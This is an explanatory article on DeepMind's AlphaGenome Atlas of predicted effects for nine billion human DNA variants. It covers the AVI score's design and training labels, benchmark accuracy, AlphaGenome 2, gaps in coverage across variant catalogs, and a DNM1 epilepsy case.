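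DeepMind used a technique called distillation to greatly reduce the computation needed for each prediction. It first trained a group of "teacher" models on the experiments. Averaging the predictions of several models usually makes them more reliable, but each variant must be run through every model. DeepMind therefore trained a single "student" model to reproduce the teachers' combined predictions, including on sequences with random mutations. The student predicts all the tracks in one run.

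DeepMind tested distillation with up to 64 teacher models. Running 64 models on every variant, at one second per prediction, would have taken more than 18,000 processor-years, compared with 285 for the student model.

Switzerland Omics, citing the Atlas paper, reports that the Atlas contains about 27,000 scores per variant on average. Without the active-allele scores, the average is roughly 15,000. This is more than the number of tracks because each expression track gives a separate score for every gene near the variant. For example, 500 expression tracks and 12 genes in range would produce 6,000 scores. The number of scores per variant therefore rises with the number of nearby genes.

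For nine billion variants, this comes to about 243 trillion numbers. The Atlas takes up about one petabyte (a million gigabytes), or around four bytes per number. DeepMind compares it with its database of predicted protein structures, which is less than one thirtieth as large. Storing the full tracks would have been impossible, since a single track at single-letter detail has a million values for each variant. The Atlas therefore contains the size of each change but not its shape along the DNA. A researcher who wants to see where in a gene the RNA changes has to run the model.

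According to Agentpedia, the Atlas has more than 100 million indels, drawn from gnomAD, the UK Biobank and All of Us, a large American health study. Indels shift the letters after them, so the predicted tracks for the original and altered sequences no longer line up. The method that DeepMind documents for the current model makes the tracks the same length so they can be compared. It gives deleted letters a signal of zero in the altered track and represents an insertion by the highest signal within it.

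### The motif collection

The effects of single changes also reveal short sequences that work as units. Suppose any change to the letters TGACTCA makes a stretch of DNA less accessible in the model, while changes to the letters on either side do nothing. TGACTCA is then probably a binding site. If the same pattern appears at thousands of other places, it is a *motif*, a recurring sequence that a particular regulatory protein or group of proteins recognizes. (TGACTCA is in fact a well-known motif, to which a family of proteins called AP-1 binds.)

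DeepMind searched its genome-wide predictions for such patterns and found more than 2,500. The Atlas lists their locations and links them to the variants that disrupt them. A disrupted motif gives a user a more specific hypothesis than a score does, because it suggests which protein has lost its binding site. A raw accessibility score of −1 means only that the signal should fall by half.

Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research used the collection to sort regulatory proteins into those that only affect whether DNA is open and those that can also turn genes on or off. The Atlas paper also includes laboratory experiments on three regulatory proteins, a small sample for a collection of this size. The proteins left the expected traces of binding where the model had predicted their motifs, and some traces appeared only in certain cell types.

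Variants can create motifs as well as destroy them. For example, one of the leukemia mutations near TAL1 inserts a few letters of DNA about 7,500 letters from the gene. AlphaGenome predicted that this insertion would increase TAL1's activity in precursors of blood cells, and in silico mutagenesis of the altered sequence highlighted a motif for the protein MYB, in agreement with earlier experiments. But a mutation that arises in a tumor may well be missing from population databases, so a cancer researcher with a similar insertion would probably have to run the model.

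### What the scores mean in coding DNA

The Atlas includes the roughly 180 million SNVs in coding DNA, among them every missense variant, although Scientific American describes it as covering everything that AlphaMissense does not. AlphaGenome has no track for how well a protein works, so its predictions for these variants are about the RNA.

A coding variant can therefore be harmful even if it has low scores on all tracks. Low scores would be correct for the sickle cell variant, for example, and for a stop-gained variant that shortens the protein by half but leaves the amount of RNA unchanged.

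AlphaGenome is useful in coding DNA when a variant disrupts splicing, as with the SPINK1 variants c.87G>A and c.86A>G. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports a test on ClinVar missense variants that AlphaMissense had classified as likely benign. The harmful variants in this group may act through splicing. AlphaGenome had the highest AUPRC, but it was only 0.18, compared with 0.16 for two specialized splicing models. With a score that low, someone working down the ranked list would find far more harmless variants than harmful ones.

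### How accurate the predictions are

DeepMind compared AlphaGenome with the best available model on each of 26 tests of variant effects. AlphaGenome did at least as well on 25, though many of its leads were small. On ClinVar's deep intronic and synonymous variants, for example, its AUPRC was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the splicing model Pangolin. Pangolin scored higher on the remaining test, a laboratory experiment on rare variants that may disrupt splicing (0.54 versus 0.51).

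The largest improvement was in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. The test used variants that fine-mapping had linked to differences in RNA between people in GTEx. For each model, DeepMind set a cut-off above which 90% of the predicted directions were right. AlphaGenome's predictions were above its cut-off for 41% of the variants, compared with 19% for Borzoi, which still left more than half of the variants without a confident prediction from AlphaGenome.

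Predicting the size of an effect is much harder. The AlphaGenome paper gives correlations between predicted and measured effects both with their signs and without:

| Effect of the variant on | Correlation with direction included | Correlation for size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| DNA accessibility in a white blood cell line | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Binding of the regulatory protein SPI1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

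The first column is higher because a model can get a reasonable correlation just by distinguishing increases from decreases. Without the signs, the correlation depends only on the sizes of the effects, and it is weak for expression and SPI1 binding. So the predicted fall of 78% for the APOL4 variant is good evidence that the gene becomes less active, but rather poor evidence that it loses about three quarters of its activity. The most extreme predictions are more trustworthy. Among variants with scores more extreme than those of 99% of common variants, the rank correlation with measured effects on expression was 0.73, compared with 0.49 overall.

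The variants in these comparisons probably all have some effect, but most of the nine billion in the Atlas do not, at least not on any nearby gene, and users usually want to find the few that do. DeepMind tested how well AlphaGenome can find them by mixing the GTEx variants with others at similar distances from a gene. AlphaGenome's scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.68, about the same as Borzoi's. The AUROC rose to 0.75 when the team trained a second model to combine AlphaGenome's scores from several kinds of track. The other tracks evidently contain information about a variant's effect on expression that the expression score misses, which is a good argument for storing thousands of scores per variant instead of one.

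The Atlas paper also reports a more direct experiment on DNM1, a gene linked to severe epilepsy. Researchers made 796 variants across 265 letters of the gene and measured splicing in five cell lines. At identifying the disruptive variants, AlphaGenome's merged splicing score had an AUPRC of 0.943, while SpliceAI scored 0.940 and Pangolin 0.939. These much smaller models were practically as good on this piece of DNA.

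Outside researchers have judged the model less favorably. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, it did much worse than GPN-Star on non-coding disease variants. It also did slightly worse than SpliceAI on deep intronic variants in genes for inherited blindness. Switzerland Omics considers the experiments in the Atlas paper impressive but too few for a catalog of this size. It would like DeepMind and its partners to choose a large set of variants of uncertain significance and publish the predictions before measuring the direction and size of each effect. That request seems fair, because most of the existing experiments cover splicing, promoters and a handful of well-studied cell lines, while the Atlas has predictions for hundreds of tissues and cell types.

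### Distant enhancers and the problem of a single cut-off

AlphaGenome's accuracy falls with the distance between a variant and the gene it affects. DeepMind tested the model on experiments that switched off enhancers one at a time to find out which genes depended on them. AlphaGenome did better than Borzoi, particularly for enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the start of a gene, and nearly as well as a model that other researchers had trained specifically for this task. But DeepMind found that AlphaGenome underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers.

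Some enhancers are too far from their genes for AlphaGenome to link the two. With the variant in the middle, the input extends about 524,000 letters on either side. The enhancer that controls SHH, in which one variant causes extra fingers or toes, is a million letters from the gene. AlphaGenome could predict that such a variant changes the enhancer's accessibility, but a user would need other evidence to connect the variant with SHH.

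Because the model underestimates distant effects, raw scores are also hard to compare between places in the genome. Suppose two variants each reduce a gene's activity by 30%, one in the promoter and the other in an enhancer 200,000 letters away. If the model predicts the first effect in full but only a tenth of the second, their raw scores are −0.36 and −0.03. A cut-off at a change of about 15%, like the one Gordenin and colleagues used in a study of mutations in body tissues, would catch the promoter variant and miss the other. A lower cut-off would include many harmless variants near promoters. Quantile scores do not solve this, because on any one track they rank variants in the same order as raw scores. Comparing variants at similar distances from the same gene is safer than applying one threshold everywhere.

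### Cell types and indirect effects

A variant in an enhancer may have an effect in only one cell type. AlphaGenome can predict such an effect only if its training data included a suitable experiment, and most of those experiments used either cell lines or tissue samples with many cell types, which dilute effects specific to one type. If a rare cell type makes up 2% of a tissue and a variant halves a gene's activity in those cells, the total for the tissue falls by only 1%, assuming all the cells use the gene equally. A score close to zero for brain tissue is therefore weak evidence about any particular type of nerve cell.

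The model also has trouble predicting differences between tissues that it does cover. DeepMind reports that it predicts the overall activity of genes well, but predicts departures from the usual level in particular cell types less well. Similarly, AlphaGenome is good at identifying splice sites, but less precise when cells use a site only part of the time or in only some tissues.

AlphaGenome's input also limits it to predicting a variant's direct effects on the surrounding DNA. Many genes code for proteins that regulate other genes, often on other chromosomes. If a variant halves the amount of such a protein, hundreds of genes may change their activity, but the Atlas will list an effect only on the gene that codes for the protein. The model also cannot predict how the body reacts over years, for example by making more of a related protein to compensate. A disease may depend more on these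 later effects than on the direct one.

### What AlphaGenome 2 changes

DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2 in November 2026, two months after the Atlas opened. It is mainly an attempt to better distinguish closely related cell types. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues acknowledge in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that the first version has difficulty with this.

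The first AlphaGenome predicts all its tracks in one run and shares nearly all of the calculation across tissues. AlphaGenome 2 takes both DNA and a second input that specifies a tissue, cell type or cell state, such as an immune cell during an infection. This second input affects the calculation from the earliest layers of the network, so the model can process the same sequence differently for different cells. For example, a motif that matters only in immune cells can affect the predictions for those cells without affecting the predictions for others.

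Gayoso and colleagues also added 3,977 tracks to the training data from experiments that measure RNA or open DNA in single cells, which avoids the mixing problem. They used RNA measurements from more than 100 million individual human cells to train a part of the model that recognizes a cell's state. A researcher can give AlphaGenome 2 the RNA profiles of up to 256 cells, perhaps from a patient's tumor, and get predictions for that kind of cell even if it was not in the training data.

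This lets the model predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. If researchers have measured only RNA in some cell type, the model can still predict which parts of its DNA are open. Such predictions need more caution, and the model labels every track accordingly. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* distinguish tracks that experiments have measured, tracks that the model can infer from another measurement in the same cells, and exploratory tracks, which DeepMind has not tested and users should treat as hypotheses.

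AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many causal variants as earlier models did for changes in gene activity in particular cell types, when each model's cut-off allowed one false alarm in ten. The comparison included the first AlphaGenome after extra training on single-cell data, so better data alone does not explain the gain. AlphaGenome 2 was also better at linking distant enhancers to their genes. It still predicts only from the DNA around a variant and the state of the cell, and has no track for how well a protein works.

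Gayoso and colleagues used AlphaGenome 2 to score nearly seven million variants that were common or already associated with a trait, across hundreds of human cell types. This set is less than 0.1% the size of the Atlas. It suits research on common diseases, where the candidates are usually common variants, but it will seldom include a rare variant found in a patient. Researchers have to run AlphaGenome 2 to get its prediction for a variant outside the set.

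The nine-billion-variant table still appears to come from the first AlphaGenome. DeepMind's documentation from late November 2026 does not mention a recomputed Atlas. Recomputing it with AlphaGenome 2 would be a far bigger job than the original run, because the first model covers all tissues at once while AlphaGenome 2 needs a separate prediction for each. With 300 cell types, nine billion variants would take 2.7 trillion predictions. The AlphaGenome Atlas team described the Atlas at its launch as "a baseline rather than an endpoint", and DeepMind could reduce the work by choosing a smaller set of cells or finding a way to speed up the model.

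Until then, a variant can have two sets of AlphaGenome scores that do not match. AlphaGenome 2 gives only raw scores, so quantile scores cannot be compared between versions. A difference between the two raw scores could come from the better model or from a different choice of cells. DeepMind recommends the new version for new analyses. It suggests the old one for reproducing earlier results and for scoring a variant in every tissue at once, which is often the first step when nobody knows where in the body the variant acts.

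## The AVI score: how the Atlas combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense

The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score combines AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense into a single number meant to indicate whether a variant deserves a closer look. Researchers who used AlphaGenome through its programming interface kept asking DeepMind for such a number, according to *DeepMind全新基因组“图谱”绘制90亿个人类基因突变的影响*, a Chinese news report (Wen, 2026). When AlphaGenome came out, Google DeepMind (2025) called it complementary to AlphaMissense, which covers only protein-coding DNA.

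AVI is a third model, far smaller than AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, that works on their outputs. It takes 18 numbers for each variant and produces a raw score, which DeepMind converts to a rank among all SNVs on the same PHRED scale as CADD. Switzerland Omics describes the design in detail.

### The 18 inputs

| Source | Input | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | DNase-seq | Open DNA, found with an enzyme that cuts it |
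| AlphaGenome | ATAC-seq | Open DNA, found with an enzyme that inserts tags |
| AlphaGenome | Protein binding | Where regulatory proteins attach |
| AlphaGenome | Histone marks | Chemical marks on the proteins around which DNA winds |
| AlphaGenome | CAGE | Where finished RNAs begin |
| AlphaGenome | PRO-Cap | Where RNAs still in production begin |
| AlphaGenome | RNA sequencing | How much RNA a gene makes |
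| AlphaGenome | Polyadenylation | Where the cell ends an RNA |
| AlphaGenome | Splicing | Which splice sites cells use |
| AlphaGenome | Contact maps | Which distant stretches of DNA touch |
| AlphaMissense | Missense score | Harm from an amino acid change |
| Ensembl VEP | Stop-gained or frameshift | Yes or no |
| Ensembl VEP | Start-lost | Yes or no |
| Ensembl VEP | Stop-lost | Yes or no |
| Conservation | PhastCons | Conservation across 470 aligned genomes |
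| Conservation | Zoonomia | Conservation across 241 mammals |
| Variant type | Insertion | Yes or no |
| Variant type | Deletion | Yes or no |

A frameshift is an indel that changes how all later bases are grouped into triplets. Start-lost and stop-lost variants destroy the triplets where translation begins and ends.

AVI uses only ten summaries of a variant's thousands of AlphaGenome scores, one for each kind of experiment, and none of them identifies a tissue. A variant that acts only in nerve cells can therefore have the same AVI score as one that acts only in the liver, and users have to check the separate predictions to tell them apart.

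The summaries also merge quite different changes. For example, AVI has one input for all histone marks. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that, for one of the leukemia mutations near the gene TAL1, AlphaGenome predicts an increase in three histone marks typical of active DNA and a decrease in two typical of silenced DNA.

None of the 18 inputs measures how essential a gene is. The stop-gained flag is the same for a smell receptor as for a protein needed for brain development. It is also the same whether the protein loses nearly all of its length or only its last amino acid. Conservation can partly compensate, because essential genes tend to evolve slowly. popEVE uses population data to compare severity between genes, but only for missense variants.

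AVI is a single number that combines the predictions of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense with conservation scores and protein-disruption flags. The AlphaGenome Atlas team's introductory description leaves out the last two, which can matter a great deal. Switzerland Omics therefore warns against crediting AlphaGenome with every success of AVI.

### A weighted sum with adjustable weights

The simplest way to combine the inputs would be to give each one a fixed weight and add up the results, as CADD does. AVI includes a sum of this kind. It then adds a second sum over the same inputs, with weights that a small neural network chooses separately for each variant. Leaving out the two indel flags, there are 16 inputs, x₁ to x₁₆, and the formula is:

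raw score = (w₁ + u₁)x₁ + (w₂ + u₂)x₂ + … + (w₁₆ + u₁₆)x₁₆ + b + c + d

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every variant. The network calculates the weights *u* and the constant *c* separately for each variant, using all 18 inputs. The last term, *d*, adjusts for insertions and deletions. It is the same for all SNVs, so it doesn't affect how they rank against each other.

In an invented example with only two inputs, splicing and conservation, variants A and B have the same predicted splicing change, but only A is at a well-conserved position.

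| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing input | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Conservation input | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fixed weights for splicing and conservation | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| The variant's own weights | 2.0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Splicing term | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.40 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20 |
| Conservation term | 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 |
| Constants | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Raw score | 2.45 | 0.35 |

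With the fixed weights alone, A would score 0.5 and B −0.1, and the gap of 0.6 would come entirely from conservation. The adjustable weights widen the gap to 2.1 because, in this example, the network has learned to give more weight to a splicing prediction at a conserved position. CADD's developers must choose which annotations to combine this way, whereas AVI's network can learn the combinations from the data.

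An adjustable weight is especially useful for an input like AlphaMissense, which provides no scores for more than 99% of SNVs because they are not missense variants.

The network is tiny, with two layers of either 16 or 32 units and roughly one or two thousand adjustable numbers in all. DeepMind switched off a random 40% of the units at each training step, a standard way to stop a network from relying too heavily on any of them. The weights *u* cannot be negative, so a larger input never directly lowers the total, though it could do so indirectly by changing the weights on the other inputs.

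The published score is the average of the outputs of six such models. DeepMind picked them from a larger set trained with different settings and samples of the data. The six differ in network size and in how they calculate the weights and the constant. Averaging makes the score depend less on the quirks of any one model.

### Rare variants as a substitute for harmful ones

DeepMind trained AVI to tell rare variants from more common ones, using version 4.1 of gnomAD. The labels are based on the *filtering allele frequency*, a cautious estimate that allows for small samples. For each ancestry group, gnomAD calculates roughly the lowest true frequency that would plausibly explain the number of copies it found, and the training uses the highest of these values. Variants below 0.1% are labeled "proxy impactful", and those from 0.1% up to 99.9% are labeled "proxy neutral". A frequency of 0.1% is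 one chromosome in 1,000, or about one carrier in 500 people.

Suppose gnomAD has 2,000 chromosomes from some group, and three of them have a certain variant. The observed frequency is 0.15%, which is above the threshold. But three copies could easily be due to chance, so the filtering frequency is only about 0.04% and the variant counts as impactful. The filtering frequency was designed to be cautious because clinicians use it to rule variants out as causes of disease, and they shouldn't rule out a harmful variant because of a few extra carriers. In AVI's training, however, this caution puts doubtful cases in the impactful class, including harmless variants that are common only in populations gnomAD has barely sampled.

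DeepMind also had to allow for differences in mutation rate, as it did with AlphaMissense, so it balanced the two classes within 96 groups of SNVs, defined by the letter change and the letters on either side. There are 12 possible letter changes, but each is equivalent to another on the opposite DNA strand, which leaves six. The neighboring letters can form 16 combinations, which makes 6 × 16 = 96 groups. A change from ACG to ATG, for example, is equally common in both classes. For indels of up to ten letters, DeepMind balanced the classes by length. This matching does not remove differences in mutation rate that depend on more distant letters.

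CADD was trained with simulated mutations as its harmful class, and AlphaMissense with variants nobody has seen. AVI's impactful variants, by contrast, all occur in real people who were well enough to take part in a study, or at least to have their DNA sequenced. A mutation that kills every embryo carrying it is in neither of AVI's training classes, so AVI has to extrapolate to it from milder ones.

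### Where rarity and harm come apart

Every mutation starts out as a single copy, so a recent variant is rare whatever its effect. Most of AVI's "impactful" variants are therefore probably harmless. But if harmless variants of every kind are equally likely to be rare by chance, this noise brings the raw scores closer together without changing their order, and the final AVI score depends only on that order.

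Diseases of old age are a harder case because natural selection barely acts on them. The APOE ε4 variant, a missense change that considerably raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, is on more than one in ten chromosomes in many populations, so it counts as neutral under AVI's rule.

Recessive diseases create a similar problem because carriers with one copy are usually healthy. If a variant has frequency *q* and people pair up at random, the chance that a child inherits two copies is *q*². At AVI's threshold of 0.001, that is one in a million. A recessive variant that on its own causes disease in more than one birth per million will therefore usually be labeled neutral. The most common cause of cystic fibrosis, a three-letter deletion, is on more than 1% of chromosomes in people of European descent, so it falls on the neutral side of the threshold, as does the sickle cell variant.

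A variant with a wrong training label can still get a correct AVI score, because frequency is used only as a label in training and is not one of the 18 inputs. The cystic fibrosis deletion, for example, can get a high score if its inputs resemble those of rare variants. But the model cannot learn a separate rule for recessive genes, because it has no input that identifies them. A high score in a recessive gene also does not mean that a patient is ill, since that depends on whether the other copy of the gene is damaged too.

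The threshold is crude, because variants with frequencies of 0.09% and 0.11% get opposite labels, while variants at 0.11% and 40% get the same one. Switzerland Omics calls the threshold pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary, and notes that such cut-offs are common in studies of rare variants. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* instead keeps the frequency information, giving each benign training example a weight based on its frequency.

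Switzerland Omics approves of DeepMind's decision not to train AVI on clinical labels, which would have carried over the habits and mistakes of the laboratories that assigned them. Clinical labels still influence AVI indirectly, because AlphaMissense is an input and its developers used ClinVar to choose between versions. Both models also learned from population frequencies. If their training sets share many variants, AlphaMissense will look more reliable on those variants than it is on new ones, and AVI may give it too much weight.

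AVI's labels also explain why its raw score is not a probability of disease. During training, a standard formula converts the raw score to a probability, so the invented score of 2.45 would become 92%. That would be the estimated chance that a variant with these inputs belongs to the rare class, in a training set where both classes are the same size. After training, DeepMind drops this conversion and averages the raw scores.

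### Splitting a score into contributions

The Atlas also has *feature attributions*, which divide each variant's AVI score among the 18 inputs. DeepMind calculates them with SHAP, a method based on an idea from game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly among players. The attribution file for all SNVs is 283.9 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the score file.

Inputs can reinforce each other, so the credit for an input depends on when it enters the calculation. In the invented example, suppose a typical variant has a splicing input of 0 and a conservation input of 0.1, which gives a raw score of −0.85. Variant A scores 2.45, so there are 3.30 points to explain. The inputs can change from the typical values to variant A's in two orders:

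| Order | Points for splicing | Points for conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing first | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| Conservation first | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The averages are the attributions, and they add up to 3.30. The same principle applies to 18 inputs, although the number of possible orders is enormous.

For a researcher with a long list of candidates, a breakdown of the score is more useful than a rank alone. If splicing accounts for most of a high score, the next step is to examine the RNA, whereas an experiment on the protein makes more sense if AlphaMissense contributes the most.

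An attribution explains how AVI arrived at its score, but that score can reflect incorrect biology. If AlphaGenome wrongly predicts a new splice site, the attribution will still point to splicing. A large contribution from conservation suggests that evolution has kept the position unchanged, but it doesn't suggest a mechanism.

Related inputs also make the contributions harder to interpret. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure open DNA, so when a variant closes an enhancer, its score is split between them, and each may look less important than it would alone. If the variant also reduces protein binding, histone marks and RNA, its score could be spread over six or seven inputs, even though all the changes have one cause. Adding up the related contributions helps, but a broken splice site can also reduce the amount of RNA, as in the APOL4 example, and then part of the score for a splicing problem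 is attributed to gene expression.

An attribution is therefore most useful for showing which underlying predictions to examine, and those predictions can suggest an experiment. When researchers at the Broad Institute followed up a high-scoring variant in the epilepsy gene DNM1, AlphaGenome predicted a false splice site that would lengthen the protein, and laboratory experiments confirmed it. In the test of 796 variants in that gene, AVI's splicing attribution was as good as AlphaGenome's merged splicing score at identifying disruptive variants. This result is encouraging for splicing, which has its own input, but it is weaker evidence for the attributions that share credit between several kinds of regulatory change.

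### What happens to AlphaMissense

For a missense variant, AVI takes the AlphaMissense score and adjusts the overall assessment based on its other inputs. The AVI and AlphaMissense scores can disagree.

The most useful disagreements involve splicing. For example, AlphaMissense cannot detect the exon skipping that the SPINK1 variant c.86A>G causes. AVI also has a splicing input, so it can rank such a variant highly even when the amino acid change looks mild.

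AVI can also give different scores to two DNA changes that have the same effect on the protein. For example, the SNVs chr1:69094:G>C and chr1:69094:G>T in the smell receptor gene OR4F5 have the same AlphaMissense score and the same conservation inputs, so any difference between their AVI scores must come from AlphaGenome.

AVI also has a start-lost flag for SNVs that destroy the start codon. AlphaMissense has no such flag and treats the loss of the first methionine as an ordinary substitution.

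The conservation inputs probably add less. AlphaMissense already relies on alignments of related proteins, so DNA conservation often repeats the same information. If AlphaMissense and conservation both overestimate the harm of changes in the core of a protein, AVI will probably do so too. DNA conservation is more informative when part of an exon has a second function, such as helping the cell recognize a nearby splice site. Agentpedia reports that AVI's advantage over its closest competitor is small for protein-altering variants, because AlphaMissense and conservation already supplied most of the information.

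AVI lacks AlphaMissense's calibrated scale from 0 to 1 and its three classes. To create an equivalent, someone would have to compare AVI scores with a set of variants whose effects are known.

The genome-wide ranking also squeezes missense variants into a narrow range of scores. AlphaMissense classifies about 23 million variants as likely pathogenic, only 0.26% of the nine billion SNVs. If AVI ranked all of them above everything else, even the lowest would score about 26. Many other variants also rank near the top, but 90 million SNVs can score above 20. A borderline missense variant and a severely damaging one could both easily exceed that threshold, while on AlphaMissense's scale they might score 0.57 and 0.99.

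It is sensible for a laboratory to look up both the AlphaMissense and AVI scores for a missense variant. A low AlphaMissense score with a high AVI score, for instance, is a good reason to check the splicing predictions. But because AlphaMissense is part of AVI, agreement between the two scores is not independent confirmation.

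## Which variants each catalog covers, with one variant looked up in all of them

A user can compare AlphaMissense with AVI only for missense variants. There are 71 million of these, about 0.8% of the 9 billion possible SNVs. PromoterAI's table is probably a similar size. If each of roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes had one transcription start site with 3,000 possible SNVs around it, the table would hold 60 million SNVs, and many genes have more than one start site. SpliceAI covers much more of the genome because it scores variants across whole genes, including introns. CADD, GPN and the Atlas have scores for practically every SNV.

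The table below shows what each catalog's stored score estimates for each type of variant. "No" means the catalog has no entry. "Near start" means PromoterAI has an entry only if the variant is within 500 letters of the start of a protein-coding gene.

| Variant type | CADD | GPN | SpliceAI | PromoterAI | AlphaMissense | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missense | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Splicing | Near start: gene activity | Damage to the protein | RNA and regulation; AVI adds protein damage |
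| Synonymous | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Splicing | Near start: gene activity | No | RNA and regulation |
| Stop-gained | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Splicing | Near start: gene activity | No | RNA and regulation; AVI adds a flag for the stop |
| Splice-site | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Splicing | Near start: gene activity | No | Splicing and amount of RNA |
| Deep intronic | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Splicing | Near start: gene activity | No | Splicing and regulation |
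| Untranslated region | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Splicing | Near start: gene activity | No | Splicing, amount of RNA, where the RNA ends |
| Promoter | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Inside a gene only: splicing | Gene activity, up or down | No | Gene activity, open DNA, protein binding |
| Enhancer | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | Inside a gene only: splicing | Near start: gene activity | No | Open DNA, protein binding, activity of genes in range |
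| Intergenic | Harm to fitness | Harm to fitness | No | Near start: gene activity | No | Open DNA, protein binding, activity of genes in range |
| Indel | Recorded indels: harm to fitness | No | Inside a gene, one letter inserted or up to four deleted: splicing | No | No | Recorded indels: RNA and regulation |
| Large rearrangement | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Large rearrangements include the loss of a whole exon and the reversal of a long stretch of DNA. They can start and end almost anywhere, so nobody can list them all. CADD's developers have a separate tool for them, CADD-SV, which summarizes annotations across the affected stretch, such as the number of binding sites for CTCF, a protein that helps fold the genome (Kircher Lab, *column annotations*). The AlphaGenome model accepts any DNA sequence, but Google DeepMind has not benchmarked its predictions for large rearrangements.

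### When a blank is not a zero

A missing score is not evidence that a variant is harmless. GeneBe, a website that collects scores for individual variants, has a page titled *9-128222854-GC-AT* on a change of two neighboring letters in the epilepsy gene DNM1 that replaces a glycine with an aspartate. The position has a PhyloP score of 10, about as high as that measure of conservation goes. Yet the page has no CADD or AlphaMissense score, evidently because the stored tables list only single-letter changes.

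For this variant, a user can still get a prediction from AlphaMissense by looking up an SNV that makes the same change to the protein. The variant changes the triplet GGC to GAT, and changing only the middle letter gives GAC, which also specifies aspartate.

Blanks can also distort a comparison between tools. *The prevalence of protein misfolding as a mechanism for hereditary deafness* tested predictors on a database of deafness variants and reported that AlphaMissense had no assessment for about 25% of the labeled ones. This was one reason the researchers moved their AlphaMissense results to the supplement. If they had counted the blanks as zeros, AlphaMissense would have appeared to call about a quarter of the labeled variants benign.

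A low score is a prediction, unlike a blank. GeneBe's *9-128247366-A-G* lists a CADD score of 0.11 for another DNM1 variant, which means about 97.5% of all SNVs score at least as high. One laboratory has classified this variant as benign for DNM1-related epilepsy, which agrees with its low CADD score.

Sometimes a low score is correct but irrelevant, because the variant acts through a process that the model does not predict. *Rare endocannabinoid system variants identified by whole-exome sequencing and structural modeling*, a study of adults with severe obesity, reports a variant that replaces an arginine with a proline in the enzyme FAAH. AlphaMissense scores it 0.884, well into the likely pathogenic class, while SpliceAI scores it 0, which the study's results table labels "benign". The variant may well leave splicing intact, but that does not show whether the enzyme still works. For another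 FAAH variant, in the untranslated region, the same table has a SpliceAI score of 0.05 and no AlphaMissense score.

The SNV that keeps the lactase gene active in adults is a non-coding example. It lies in an intron of a neighboring gene, so SpliceAI's files should include it, but its score, presumably close to zero, would be irrelevant to the variant's effect on lactase. PromoterAI has no entry for it.

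The Atlas covers enhancer variants across the genome, but a low score is weaker evidence of no effect for these variants than it is for splicing variants. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, told Kahn that AlphaGenome works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers.

### Gaps in the reference genome

"Every possible SNV" means every SNV in the reference genome that the catalog uses, which for the Atlas is GRCh38, also called hg38. GRCh38 has about 3.1 billion positions, but the bases at roughly 150 million of them are unknown and marked N in the file, so no catalog can list SNVs there. The remaining positions allow almost 8.9 billion SNVs, which rounds to nine billion.

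Google DeepMind's FAQs give the exact release of the reference genome but do not list any regions that the Atlas leaves out or mention the separate DNA in mitochondria. The unknown positions are therefore the only certain omission.

Scores for variants near a gap may also be less reliable. If a variant is 100,000 letters from the end of a chromosome, about 40% of AlphaGenome's million-letter input has no real sequence and is padded with Ns. According to Google DeepMind's documentation, predictions for heavily padded sequences are not benchmarked.

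The missing regions matter for human variation. Gordenin and colleagues assembled nearly complete genomes for some of their donors and found elevated mutation rates in centromeres (the pinched middle parts of chromosomes) and segmental duplications (long stretches of DNA that occur more than once in the genome), both of which are inaccessible with standard references. They also traced eight new insertions in one donor's colon to a mobile piece of DNA on chromosome 12 that is missing from GRCh38. A variant inside that piece has no position in the reference, so none of these catalogs has a row for it.

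A variant in duplicated DNA can be hard to look up even when the catalog has a row for it. For example, the last part of DNM1 has more than sixty close copies elsewhere in the genome, many of them on chromosomes 15 and Y. If a laboratory reads a short fragment that matches several copies, it may not know which row to look up.

A user also needs the right version of the reference. *Variant #0000908423* (Harms, 2022) lists a DNM1 variant at position 130,988,268 of the previous reference, which is position 128,225,989 of GRCh38. Searching the Atlas with the old number would lead to a position about 2.8 million letters away. A mismatched reference letter would reveal the mistake, but two unrelated positions have the same letter about a quarter of the time.

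Indels have a similar problem. Deleting any one A from AAAA leaves the same sequence, so laboratories may record the deletion at different positions. Google DeepMind's software includes a function that moves an indel to the leftmost equivalent position. Without this step, a search could miss an indel that the catalog contains.

### An unsolved case of epilepsy

The catalogs can differ greatly on a single variant, such as chr9:128225994:G>A, an SNV in DNM1. Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute were re-examining several unsolved cases with the GREGoR Consortium, which studies unexplained rare genetic disorders. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that also impairs brain function. This variant stood out when the team ranked the patient's variants by AVI score. Kohli and Avsec say previous research had overlooked the variants in this search.

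DNM1 codes for dynamin 1, a protein that pinches small bubbles off membranes. Nerve cells use it to recycle the bubbles that carry their chemical signals. The gene was already a well-known cause of epileptic encephalopathy, so the difficulty was recognizing that a variant in one of its introns could be harmful.

Cells can make DNM1 RNA with either exon 10a or exon 10b. Laboratories usually treat the transcript with 10b as the standard. GeneBe's *9-128225994-G-A* places the variant deep inside an intron of that transcript, 1,605 letters from the nearest exon. But in the form with exon 10a, which is important in the brain, the variant is only 41 letters before that exon. A laboratory that checks only the standard transcript could easily dismiss the variant.

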